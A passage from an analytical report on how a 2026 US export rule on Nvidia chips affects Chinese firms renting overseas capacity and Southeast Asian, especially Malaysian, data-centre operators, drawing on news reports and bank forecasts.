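Few measurements of the rule's effects exist yet. Most of the information comes from anonymous sources or forecasts by banks and rating agencies.

#### Reports from the companies involved

Nvidia was already putting pressure on operators before BIS acted. It asked its overseas partners to get 51% of their business from non-Chinese customers, measured by revenue according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). This is much looser than the BIS rule, because an operator could comply and still rent nearly half its chips to ByteDance. But an operator that had built its business around one Chinese customer would have to find at least as much business from non-Chinese customers.

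Chinese companies had also begun to prepare by 12 November, four days before the announcement. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing Nvidia capacity overseas, other companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it, and smaller AI developers were considering similar steps. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) attributes these details to three unnamed people, who said the companies feared that the Nvidia scandal would lead to tighter restrictions. It is unclear how much capacity the companies reserved. Their haste suggests that they did not expect to replace rented Nvidia chips easily, which gives some support to the third premise.

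After BIS announced the rule, Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). It also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thought this might lead Nvidia to restrict itself and gradually lose its competitive edge (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel*).

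On 26 November the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro had told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment, and the two server makers did not respond. A short pause to sort out licences would look the same at this stage as a lasting withdrawal, so the report is weak evidence of how many chips the region will eventually get.

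Two of the newspaper's sources said some bankers had stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani's ByteDance project. If they are right, the rule affected the largest known rental in Malaysia within a week, well before the 90-day deadline for existing providers. Neither ByteDance nor Aolani responded to requests for comment.

#### Malaysia's exposure

Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, at least in absolute terms. It approved RM385.7 billion ($92.1 billion) of data-centre investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). These approvals cover planned spending, some of which may never happen.

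The official figures also show a slowdown that started before the rule. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of investment in data centres and cloud services in the first half of 2026, and Mustaffa reports a total of RM123.5 billion for the first nine months. The third-quarter figure was therefore RM27.7 billion, about 42% below the average of the previous two quarters. Approvals come in large, irregular amounts, so one weak quarter does not prove a trend. But if the fourth quarter is also weak, it would be a mistake to blame the US rule for the whole decline.

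The state of Malaysia's data-centre industry was another reason for caution. In July the rating agency S&P said the industry was in "reset mode" and estimated that developers would need about $20 billion over three years for buildings and equipment (Xinhua's *S&P expects Malaysia to triple data center capacity by 2030* (2026)). Investors were already asking about financing and returns, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026).

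The forecasts since the rule measure different things:

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Natixis, an investment firm | 32%, with an upper bound of 63% | Working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia with Chinese links |
| Natixis | Over 45% in Malaysia and about 15% in Singapore | The same, by country |
| Unnamed former manager of a Malaysian project | Up to half | Signed future capacity in Southeast Asia that "may not happen" |
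| Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank | About 10% | Planned Malaysian capacity at risk from a separate US plan |

Natixis based its 32% figure on known owners and tenants (Low, 2026, *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*). Its 63% figure assumes that every unknown tenant is Chinese, so it is almost certainly too high. Even the lower figure does not measure lost business, because a data centre with a Chinese owner may serve local customers, and a Chinese tenant may run ordinary servers that need no licence.

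The estimate of up to half comes from one person, who explained to Mustaffa that operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, and had reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients. The potential profit could outweigh the penalty for not using the power. Some of this capacity might therefore not have been built even without the rule.

#### Operators looking for new customers

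Operators that lose Chinese customers would probably look first to American companies to replace them. According to Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026), S&P said on 25 November that some operators in Johor might have to find new tenants, and that lower rents, lost customers and extra spending could make their debts harder to service. Kenanga expects demand to shift towards US-based customers and operators without Chinese links. Both are forecasts, and there are no figures yet for how many operators have replaced a Chinese tenant with a Western one.

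Only 0.7% of Johor's colocation space is vacant, the lowest rate among the major markets in Asia and the Pacific, so tenants who want space there have few alternatives to these operators. But the rate is low partly because of demand from Chinese companies that may now have to leave, and it could rise quickly if several large ones left at once.

Banks have a lot at stake in the region's data centres. According to Natixis, 84% of them are colocation facilities, and bank loans provide most of the funding. If a Chinese tenant leaves, the operator still has to repay the loan. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective", and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding.

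Builders are less exposed to the restrictions. Malaysian contractors won a record RM18.2 billion of data-centre work in 2026, and those that the Malaysian bank Kenanga follows work mostly for American companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026). Kenanga and RHB, another Malaysian bank, both expected the restrictions to have a limited effect on contractors.

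That protection depends on American companies continuing to build in Malaysia. In November President Trump announced a plan to restrict them from building data centres overseas. Kenanga thinks about 36% of their overseas capacity could move back to the United States, and bases its figure of 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity on this. It does not expect a full withdrawal, because some customers need servers nearby and American data centres are short of power. Washington has not settled the details, and Kenanga expects the effects to become clearer in 2027.
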